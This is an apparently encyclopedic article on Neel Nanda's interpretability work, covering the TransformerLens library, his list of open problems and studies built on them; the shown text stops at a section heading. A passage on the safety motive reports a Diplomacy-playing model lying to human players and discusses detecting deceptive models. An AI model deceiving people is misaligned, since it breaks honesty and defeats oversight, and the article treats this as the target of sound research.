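# Neel Nanda's field-building in mechanistic interpretability: TransformerLens, the 200 open problems and public teaching

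## Nanda's independent period and what newcomers to the field lacked

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training a network produces millions or billions of numbers that together do a job well, such as continuing a piece of text. Nobody chooses those numbers by hand or knows in advance what procedure they carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure, a task Neel Nanda has compared to reverse engineering a compiled program back to its source code.

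Nanda worked on mechanistic interpretability at the AI company Anthropic from late 2021, left in 2022, and joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in early 2023. In between, he worked independently and produced much of what newcomers then used to enter the field: the software library TransformerLens, a list of 200 open research problems, and a body of guides, videos and reference material.

### What a transformer does with a sentence

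Modern language models are transformers. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a good model continues with "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Eiffel Tower" might become "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". It then looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Each later layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of the layers so far.

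The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. For every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query (roughly, what kind of information would be useful here), a key (what kind of information this position contains) and a value (the information itself). The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the results into weights *a(i,j)* that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ *a(i,j)v(j)*, to the stream at position *i*.

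An MLP layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the token that came next.

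In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Nanda used the Eiffel Tower as an example of how attention heads and MLP neurons might work together. David Bau and Kevin Meng had found suggestive evidence that a model gathers the phrase at its last token, retrieves the fact about Paris there, and moves it to the "of" at the end of the sentence. Nanda guessed that attention heads bring "E", "iff" and "el" to the position of "Tower", that some MLP neurons respond to exactly this combination by adding a "Paris" direction to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers carry that information to the end of the sentence. Nobody had yet traced the retrieval step neuron by neuron.

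### Circuits, induction heads and superposition

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together perform an identifiable computation. One standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". By 2022, though, the circuit researchers had studied most widely was a simpler one built around induction heads.

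Nanda explained induction heads with his own name in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. "Nanda" is normally an unlikely guess after "Neel", but it is a very good one if "Neel Nanda" has already occurred five times in the text. To use this pattern, the model has to find an earlier "Neel" and identify the word that followed it. A single head cannot easily do so, because it compares keys one at a time and the key for "Nanda" holds no information about the neighbouring token. Two heads can do it in sequence, starting with a head in an earlier layer that copies the information that the previous token was "Neel" into the residual stream at "Nanda". The induction head, in a later layer, can then use a key that encodes this information. The query from the latest "Neel" matches that key, and the head raises the logit for "Nanda".

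Induction heads are general enough to work even on random tokens. Models predict the repeated parts of a random string well, though they saw little like that in training. Researchers at Anthropic, including Nanda, first found induction heads in toy models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and then in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

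Attention heads are comparatively easy to study because researchers can print out their attention weights and see which positions each head draws on. This can mislead, since by the middle of the network the residual stream at a position may hold little information about the token that started there. Neurons are harder to study. Researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, a property of the input such as "this token is a verb", but in language models it often does not. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 4,000 neurons may encode far more than 4,000 features by giving each its own direction in the 4,000-dimensional space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active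 at once.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes an activation vector *x* from the model, expands it into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. In the usual version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most of the feature strengths to zero. If all goes well, each entry of *f* corresponds to something a person can recognise. The method belongs to a later period. Nanda's list of open problems, from the end of 2022, has a whole category on superposition but does not discuss sparse autoencoders.

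### From Anthropic to DeepMind

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020. He writes in *About Me* that he had interned at two trading firms, and that he spent the year after graduation learning what AI safety research involved through internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. None of the three projects suited him much, but he came away convinced that AI safety was a real problem and that he could do useful work on it.

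Then Chris Olah, who had led the early work on interpreting the insides of image models, offered him a job at Anthropic. Nanda hesitated because he worried that the work would be narrow and tedious, and has since said that his reasoning was poor but his decision was correct. He started in late 2021, judging by *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021), where he wrote that December that he had recently begun working there. In 2025 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team. At Anthropic he helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which set out much of the vocabulary above, and he coined its terms for the ways one head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values.

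Nanda's reasons for leaving are less clear than his reasons for joining. In his note on the TransformerLens page, he mentions his departure but does not explain it. He wrote the library after he left, and its citation is dated 2022, which suggests he had left by the end of that year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant for his independent research on interpretability and did not mention software or teaching in its notice.

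What the independent period did for Nanda himself is well documented. He told The Inside View that he became sure he wanted to stay in the field only after he had left Anthropic and succeeded at something that was plainly his own. That was a study of "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. Nanda trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo *p* (clock arithmetic, where the count returns to zero at *p*) and worked out how it did so. The network treats the numbers as rotations around a circle. For certain frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, with *k* a whole number, it represents each input by its sine and cosine, and then combines them through identities such as

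cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.

The logit for each candidate answer *c* follows cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which peaks when *c* is the right answer. A full turn around the circle returns the angle to its starting point, so the modulo requires no separate step. Nanda had not expected to find trigonometry in the network. The result also suggested that outsiders could contribute to the field, since one person without a laboratory had reverse engineered a whole network, though a tiny one.

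Nanda was still independent when he recorded the AXRP interview, but was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He joined around February 2023, expecting to be an individual researcher. A few months later the team's lead stepped down, and Nanda took over.

### What an outsider lacked in 2022

The field was very small. Nanda's interviewer on The Inside View estimated that it had five people when Nanda joined, and Nanda agreed, adding that it had grown to 30 to 50 by 2023. These figures are impressions that depend on whom one counts, but they are consistent with how few results the field had. Nanda told AXRP that there were three well-understood circuits in real language models, and that he wanted at least twenty so that researchers could test new techniques on more than a handful of known answers.

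Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability had trouble getting started. Good open-source software existed for running and training models, but there was very little for looking inside them. Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built such a tool, Garcon, for internal use at Anthropic. Nanda had got used to it, and when he tried to work without it he became, in his words on the TransformerLens page, "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He modelled the core features of TransformerLens on Garcon.

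The literature was another barrier. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda complained that the field's jargon was scattered across papers that were mostly well written but not designed as introductions. For example, several people told him that *A Mathematical Framework*, which he considers the best paper he has worked on, had made no sense to them until they heard him talk through it.

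Mentors were the scarcest resource for newcomers and the hardest to replace with written material. In the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda warned that mentors are hard to find and that his own capacity was limited, and he suggested writing to junior researchers, such as PhD students. He also described two opposite mistakes he kept seeing in beginners, which a supervisor would normally correct. Some thought they had to master a great deal before attempting any research, while others expected research to be easy and took being stuck for the first week as proof that they were unfit for it.

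### Why Nanda wanted more people in the field

Nanda argued for removing these obstacles first because the field was young. Many questions had never been tackled, usually because too few people worked in the field. He also argued that many important problems required only a small model and a Colab notebook, Google's browser-based programming environment. Experiments on small models finish quickly, so beginners soon find out whether an idea is wrong. Nanda had a scientific motive too, writing that it offended him that programs could in effect speak English when nobody knew how to write such a program by hand.

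The argument that mattered most for safety concerned deception. A capable model might do a task well because it is trying to help, or because it has learned that good behaviour now serves some other end, and its outputs could look the same in both cases. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of a model that played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and successfully lied to human players. If such a model proposes a joint invasion of Germany, the other player can't tell from the message alone whether the offer is sincere. Someone who really understood the computation behind the message would know. Nanda thought such a check would be worthwhile even if a team had to spend two years looking for signs of misalignment in a single system, though one that took a day would be far better. He said the field was "moderately far" from being able to look into a system and tell whether it was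 deceptive.

The models that a beginner can afford to study are too simple to deceive anyone, so the safety argument depends on lessons from small models carrying over to large ones. Nanda acknowledged that there was little evidence for this. The main evidence was the induction head, which appeared in toy models and then in every larger model that anybody checked. He granted that critics had a point about cherry-picking, since induction, indirect object identification and modular addition are all tidy, algorithmic tasks. He also said that the methods might work up to some level of difficulty and fail completely beyond it, which was consistent with everything known. He was optimistic because the field had repeatedly surprised him. For example, he had expected the early results on image models not to transfer to language, but they did. Such surprises are a fair reason to continue the research,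 but they are rather weak evidence that it will succeed on deception in particular.

Growing the field could also do harm. Researchers who understood networks well could use that knowledge to build more powerful ones, and Nanda called this by far his strongest guess at how his work might be harmful on net. He pointed to a paper on S4, a new network architecture, that compared its design with induction heads and may have drawn on them. Part of his answer was a rule of thumb for publication. He worried most about work that could directly improve frontier models, and less about studies of small models and specific circuits, which he was encouraging newcomers to do.

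The library, the problem list and the teaching each dealt with a different obstacle, and Nanda meant people to use them together. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon, describes the shortest route through them. The reader watches his video on what a transformer is, skims the TransformerLens demonstration, and copies it into a new Colab notebook with a free graphics processor and no technical setup. The reader then picks an appealing problem from the list and starts, keeping the glossary open for unfamiliar terms. A longer guide covers the background for anyone with more than a weekend. The list also refers readers to the library and the glossary, and Nanda rated its problems by difficulty, so that someone without a supervisor has at least a rough idea of what a beginner could finish in two weeks.

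## TransformerLens: how the library reads and changes a model's internals

Nanda first called his library EasyTransformer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues built on that version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which explains how a language model performs indirect object identification. The earliest *transformer-lens* release listed on piwheels is version 0.2.0, dated 25 December 2022. Version 1.0.0 followed three weeks later, shortly before Nanda joined DeepMind.

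Joseph Bloom was the next maintainer of TransformerLens, and he handed it to Bryce Meyer in April 2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, the release announcement that May, Meyer introduced himself as a software engineer with no research background. In his first month, he and about 20 contributors cleared a backlog of around 30 proposed changes, many of which had waited a long time for a reply.

### One implementation, with a name for every activation

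Most open language models are available through HuggingFace, a company whose software library contains a separate implementation of each model design. The same quantity can have a different name, shape or location in each one. The original version of TransformerLens has a single implementation, HookedTransformer, and converts a model's published weights to fit it when loading the model.

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The published version of GPT-2 stores the weights for queries, keys and values in one large matrix. TransformerLens splits them up and gives each head its own slice, which leaves the computation unchanged but lets a researcher pick out one head without working out which columns belong to it.

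TransformerLens names every activation. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters layer 0, the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds that layer's attention weights, one square grid per head. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits and all these activations. The names are the same for every model, so a researcher can repeat an analysis on another model by changing one word in the loading command. Nanda used this to chart the induction heads of 40 models.

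To change an activation, the researcher attaches a hook, a function that receives the activation at a named point while the model runs. The function's return value replaces the original activation, and the rest of the model runs using the new value. In the demo, Nanda performs an ablation, or removal, by setting the values of one head in layer 0 to zero while GPT-2 Small processes a sentence. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so this head matters little for this sentence.

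A hook can also read an activation without changing it. Nanda finds induction heads this way. He feeds the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. In the second half, an induction head should always attend 49 places back, to the token just after the earlier copy of the current token. A hook on the attention weights averages the attention at that distance for every head, and head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. Beginners may not realize that hooks stay attached to the model until something removes them, so if an experiment crashes halfway, its hook may distort the next one.

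Nanda designed TransformerLens to make exploration fast. In the library's *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, he writes that he wanted "to make it easy for research to feel like play", with as little delay as possible between having an idea and seeing the result.

### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

By default, HookedTransformer also rewrites some of a model's weights into an equivalent but simpler form. The main example involves LayerNorm, which transformers such as GPT-2 apply whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm takes the vector *x* at one position, subtracts its mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, giving *x̂* = (*x* − μ)/σ. It then multiplies *x̂* entry by entry by a learned vector γ and adds a learned vector β. The layer multiplies the result by its weight matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*.

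Multiplying entry by entry by γ is the same as multiplying by a matrix with γ on its diagonal, so the last steps collapse into one:

(*x̂* ⊙ γ + β)*W* + *b* = *x̂W*′ + *b*′, where *W*′ = diag(γ)*W* and *b*′ = *b* + β*W*.

The library computes *W*′ and *b*′ once, at loading, and doesn't use γ and β after that. A researcher who inspects *W*′ sees what the layer does with *x̂*, whereas *W* alone leaves out the scaling by γ. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the library also adjusts every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has mean zero. The division by σ has to stay because σ depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

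Folding turns the β of GPT-2's final LayerNorm into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token in the vocabulary, about +7 for a comma and −3.8 for the rarest tokens. This effect is hard to see in the published weights. " John" gets 2.90 and " Mary" 1.60, so with everything else equal, the model gives John about 3.7 times the probability of Mary. An experiment in which Mary was always the right answer would therefore understate how well the model does the task.

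The rewriting can also cause problems, because the weights in memory are no longer the published ones. Tuned Lens, which turns the residual stream at intermediate layers into predictions, applies the final LayerNorm itself, and its tutorial tells users to switch folding off.

### Which heads produce "Mary"?

The exploratory demo is a quick, rough version of the study by Wang and colleagues. They had found a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that identifies the names in a sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nanda uses four sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". Each has two versions, one for each right answer, to cancel the model's bias towards John.

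He measures the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.55 over the eight prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Eight prompts is a small sample, and the individual values range from 1.72 to 5.77, but Wang and colleagues found a similar average, 3.56, over 100,000 examples.

Direct logit attribution splits this number among the model's components. This works because the residual stream is a sum of the starting vector and the components' outputs *c*ᵢ. Each name has a direction *u* in the output matrix, and the projection of the stream on that direction gives the name's logit. The logit difference is therefore also a sum,

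Σᵢ *c*ᵢ · (*u*_right − *u*_wrong) / σ,

and each term is one component's direct contribution. Only a handful of the 144 heads contribute much. Head 9 in layer 9, or L9H9, adds 2.99, and L9H6 also adds a lot. L10H7 and L11H10 push towards the wrong name. The strongest positive heads attend from the last token to the indirect object, which suggests that they copy that name into the output. Wang and colleagues call them name movers.

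The method measures only how much each component contributes directly to the answer. A head that detects that "John" occurs twice can be essential and still score close to zero, because other heads have to turn its information into a prediction. The method also treats σ as fixed, though σ depends on every component in the sum.

Activation patching can find the earlier steps. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, here the same sentence with the other name as the giver. The corrupted run is then repeated with one activation copied in from the clean run, and the score is

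(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the clean answer completely. In the demo the clean value is 3.55 and the corrupted value −3.55, so a patch that left the model undecided between the names would score 0.5.

Nanda patches the residual stream at every layer and position. Up to layer 7, nearly all the relevant information is at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move it to the last token. When he patches single heads, he finds three groups. Early heads such as L3H0 detect the repetition, middle heads such as L8H6 carry that information to the end of the sentence, and late heads such as L9H9 use it to determine where they attend. These groups match the outline of the published circuit, though Nanda missed many of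 its minor heads.

A patching result depends heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. These two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so the experiment can't detect whatever makes the model predict a name next, since that is the same in both runs. A high score can also be misleading. The first MLP layer scores high, but Nanda suspects this happens on almost any task in GPT-2 Small, because later layers seem to use its output in place of the original token vectors. Patching also doesn't show how the important components connect.

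### Backup heads

L9H9 contributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference between the right and wrong names, so removing it should leave about 0.57. When Nanda sets its output to zero at the last token in the TransformerLens demo, the difference falls only to 2.92, because other heads make up most of the loss. L10H7 had been reducing the difference and now reduces it much less, which adds back about 1. L10H10 increases the difference by about 0.8 more than before.

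Wang and colleagues had seen this on a larger scale. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They called these heads backup name movers and guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours networks with spare capacity. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

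*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of self-repair to LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes σ smaller, and dividing by a smaller σ makes every remaining contribution larger. On the tokens where a head had the most direct effect, σ fell in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers removed the head. LayerNorm explains little of the self-repair in Nanda's example, where σ fell by only about 4 per cent.

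Because of backup heads, an ablation can badly understate what a component does. Ablation puts L9H9's contribution at 0.63, about a fifth of the figure from direct logit attribution. Both figures are correct, but direct logit attribution measures what the head writes in the intact model, while ablation measures what the model loses without it. Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, yet Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than the full model, or the reverse, with gaps of up to 3.09.

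### Toy models and the research that used them

Nanda also trained 12 toy language models and released them with the library. They have one to four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each depth has three versions: one with attention layers only, one with ordinary MLP layers, and one whose MLP layers use SoLU, a function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. He trained them all on 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent Python code. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order, so that researchers could attribute differences between them to the design. Nanda saved about 200 snapshots of each model during training so researchers can study when a circuit forms.

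*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) uses the four-layer model with ordinary MLP layers to show another way that method can fail. A head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer erase about 90 per cent of what it wrote. Direct logit attribution still credits the first-layer head with affecting the output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it cannot have been using the sentence. They recommend checking the method's results with activation patching and a varied set of prompts.

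All four authors listed themselves as independent and did part of the work during the training programmes ARENA and MATS, which makes them the kind of user Nanda had in mind. The TransformerLens page lists other research done with the library, including Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's circuit for Python docstrings in the four-layer attention-only model, and Arthur Conmy and colleagues' method for finding circuits automatically.

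Figures for wider use are patchy. Snyk's *transformer-lens* page listed 90 contributors and 1,418 stars (user bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) in September 2024. depscope's *transformer-lens* page gives 19,350 downloads a week for version 3.1.0, from 2026. Automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so the number of people using the library is probably much smaller.

### What the single implementation cost

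Contributors had to write code by hand to fit each new model design into HookedTransformer, and make sure that the rewritten model gave the same logits as the HuggingFace version. Meyer found in 2024 that many people did not know how to add a model, and that missing models were among users' most common complaints.

Small discrepancies remained even when the code was right. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports typical logit differences of about 0.002 for Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of its "expert" subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts receive a token, which makes the error grow. An error of 0.002 would hardly matter beside a logit difference of 3.55, but a mistake in a new adaptation could cause a much larger error, and a user might never notice.

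In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues compared the speed of TransformerLens with that of their own library, NNsight, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The patching test used 32 indirect object identification examples.

| Model | Loading, TransformerLens | Loading, NNsight | Patching, TransformerLens | Patching, NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 9.0 s | 3.5 s | 0.21 s | 0.07 s |
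| Gemma-7B | 21.6 s | 6.4 s | 0.21 s | 0.23 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 s | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.34 s |

Loading took roughly three times as long (an extra 15 seconds), probably because of the conversion, but patching was just as fast on the two larger models. The loading delay is minor. Memory is a more serious limit, as *TDHook* (2025) found that the conversion needs extra memory and scales poorly with model size.

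The single implementation also assumes that a model outputs a score for every token in a vocabulary. Reward models, which grade other models' answers during training, output a grade instead. *reward-lens* (2026) gives this as its reason for building a separate library directly on HuggingFace models.

### Wrapping the original model instead

NNsight leaves the original implementation in place. The researcher writes ordinary Python inside a marked block to specify which activations to read or change, and NNsight records these steps as a graph without running them. When the block ends, NNsight inserts the steps into the model's own computation and runs the two together. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value and gave the model the text "The truth is the", which it continued with "lie" instead of "truth".

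Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can also send the graph to another computer. NDIF, a shared service run by the same group, keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on them. Anthropic's Garcon also worked remotely, but each user needed a separate copy of the model. In tests on one family of models, for those with about 3 billion parameters or more, using NDIF was faster than loading the model oneself. NDIF also lets researchers study models that few academics could run themselves, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

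NNsight lacks TransformerLens's common set of names. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. NNsight also inherits every change that HuggingFace makes. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes an update that changed the output format of Llama and Qwen layers and caused errors in many interpretability experiments without warning.

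Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight, to restore the common names. The expression `model.layers_output[5]` gives the output of layer 5 in any supported model. Each time a model loads, nnterp checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to one, and that interventions change the output. These checks caught the HuggingFace change on the day it appeared. Dumas says they are sanity checks and can miss subtle bugs. The project's page for nnterp version 1.3.0 still lists access to queries, keys and values as a feature to add, though TransformerLens had offered it from the start.

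### TransformerBridge

TransformerLens has adopted the same approach. Jonah Larson, who succeeded Meyer as primary maintainer in February 2026, released version 3.0 on 17 April. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls the single implementation "a beautiful design in theory" and says that adding models had been the library's biggest problem. TransformerBridge, which Meyer largely designed, replaces this implementation. It keeps the HuggingFace model and wraps it. For each model design, a short adapter identifies the attention layer, the MLP layer and other parts, and the library attaches its usual hooks there.

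The range of models the library supports grew quickly. HookedTransformer supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and the project's page now lists more than 50 architecture families. These include Mamba models, which do not use attention, though support for them is experimental. The 9,000 models are those that fit an existing adapter, and a separate table shows which ones the maintainers have verified end to end. Larson is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters.

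Caching and hooks work as before, and the old activation names are still accepted. However, TransformerBridge does not fold LayerNorm or centre the weights unless the user asks, which matters to anyone repeating earlier work. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users who rely on the old processing, for example for direct logit attribution, should call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. Without that step, GPT-2's predictions will be the same, but its internal values will differ from those in older papers and tutorials.

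TransformerBridge also launched without HookedTransformer's option for splitting a model across several graphics processors, a drawback for a design meant to support larger models. Larson expected to add it within about three months. HookedTransformer still works in all 3.x versions, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major release.

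## The 200 open problems: how the list was built and what came of it

Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. The sequence opens with a getting-started guide and an introduction, followed by one post for each of nine research areas. In each of these posts, he explains why he cares about the area, gives advice and resources, and lists the problems. Some of the advice is about how to avoid fooling oneself, such as looking for inputs on which the model fails, because it is easy to invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour.

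A reader, Jay Bailey, copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Another volunteer, Kunvar, made a version on the document service Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The Coda version has 339 numbered entries, partly because closely related questions have separate numbers. Six entries, for instance, are about whether a larger toy model fixes the mistakes of a smaller one.

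| Area | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Explain one neuron in a one-layer model completely |
| Circuits in real models | 38 | How does a model choose the right pronoun? |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | How does a small transformer permute a list? |
| Superposition | 45 | Does information about position in the text get dimensions of its own? |
| Training dynamics | 38 | What changes inside a model during fine-tuning? |
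| Techniques and tools | 59 | Find cases where ablation gives a misleading result |
| Image models | 18 | Write a detector for curves by hand |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Interpret a small model that plays the video game Pong |
| Learned features | 63 | Find neurons that tell the German "die" from the Dutch one |

### From A to D

Nanda rated each problem by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks, after some preparation. One is to train a small transformer to sort fixed-length lists, then work out how it does so. B problems are still within a beginner's reach but need at least several weeks. One is to explain how a model given the text "the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" predicts that "RFU" comes next.

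C problems are harder or vaguer, and might take an intern two or three months. For example, language models sometimes know real phone numbers, and Nanda asks how they store them. For D problems he had only a rough idea, and the researcher would have to plan the project first. One D problem is about how models improve smoothly and predictably as they grow. Nanda suggests that a model may learn in a great many tiny jumps that average out to a smooth curve, and asks for evidence for or against this.

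He called the ratings rough and subjective, and gave many problems a range such as B–C. The Coda table shows only one letter from each range. In the table, about a fifth of the problems are rated A and only 15 are rated D.

Nanda wrote the list mainly for people new to the field, so he chose problems he thought they could most easily make progress on. He warned that many important problems were less concrete and that he had mostly left them out. A newcomer without a supervisor needs a question with a recognisable answer, and Nanda thought a failed project was still worthwhile if the person learned a lot. As a result, the list is a poor guide to what mattered most. The reinforcement learning section, for example, has no problems rated A, the easiest level, although it includes work on agents that learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently in new environments, which is close to the safety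 worry behind the whole field.

### Neuroscope

Many of the 63 problems on learned features refer the reader to Neuroscope, a website Nanda built. It shows the passages that most activate each neuron in several language models. The reader looks for a pattern in the passages, guesses what the neuron responds to, and tests the guess by running new text through the model. Researchers at Anthropic had already found a neuron that responds to numbers when they describe groups of people, and Nanda hoped readers would find more like it.

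He also recommended the site to people who didn't know where to start. One reader had loaded a one-layer model and felt lost because there was no particular task to explain. Nanda suggested browsing neurons until something interesting turned up, then looking for a task the model does consistently.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what it represents. It may respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at moderate ones, and it may seem to have one meaning in web text and another in Python code. Several problems on the list involve looking for such cases.

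### Continuing a sequence

In problem 2.2, rated B, Nanda asks how a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5", or "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". A year later, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) answered a good part of this question in *Successor Heads*. They found attention heads that take in a token such as "Monday" and raise the logit of the next token in the series.

To find such heads, they calculated what each head would do to the output if it attended only to a single token *t*:

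*W*_U *W*_OV MLP₀(*W*_E(*t*)).

Here *W*_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, *W*_OV is the head's transformation of whatever it attends to, and *W*_U converts the result into logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues ran the test on numbers, days, months, letters and similar series, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in models from three families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

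They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer and found ten features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head produce "eighth". Such edits worked 89 per cent of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, as long as the new digit was larger than the old one. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, and the features could not steer days or letters at all, so the explanation is incomplete.

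The same head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, helped with acronyms (problem 2.4) and numbered lists (problem 2.3). In 64 passages where the next list item needed a number or letter, no other head raised the logit of the correct one more.

Gould and colleagues thank Nanda for a helpful discussion but do not cite the list. They certainly knew of it, since in its introduction Nanda thanks two of the four authors, Euan Ong and Arthur Conmy, for feedback. It is impossible to tell whether the list gave them the idea.

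### Recalling a fact

Problem 2.7, rated C, is about how a model retrieves a fact, which Nanda had discussed using the Eiffel Tower as an example. Earlier work had located the important layers, and Nanda asked whether anyone could narrow this down to heads or neurons.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

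Their main method, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another across several neighbouring layers. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt ("is owned by") in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

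Next, Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the subject's last token, converting it at each layer into a ranking of words. More of the top 50 words relate to the subject in later layers. For "Iron Man" they include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top words appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they switched off a run of early MLP layers, this share fell by about 88 per cent, whereas switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

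The last step is to pick the right fact out of this collection. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was already the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token. Before that step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads do much more than copy a finished answer. This corrects Nanda's guess about the Eiffel Tower, though he was right about the MLP layers.

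The study only partly answers Nanda's question. Geva and colleagues found a single head whose weights link the subject to the answer in about 30 per cent of the cases where an attention layer extracted the answer in GPT-2, but they did not trace the process to individual neurons. The result may also depend on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models, but reports that facts are more concentrated in the attention layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

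The list probably did not lead to this work. Geva and colleagues do not mention it, and they say they wanted to explain another team's finding that one can change a fact by editing weights far from where the fact seemed to be stored.

### Adding two numbers

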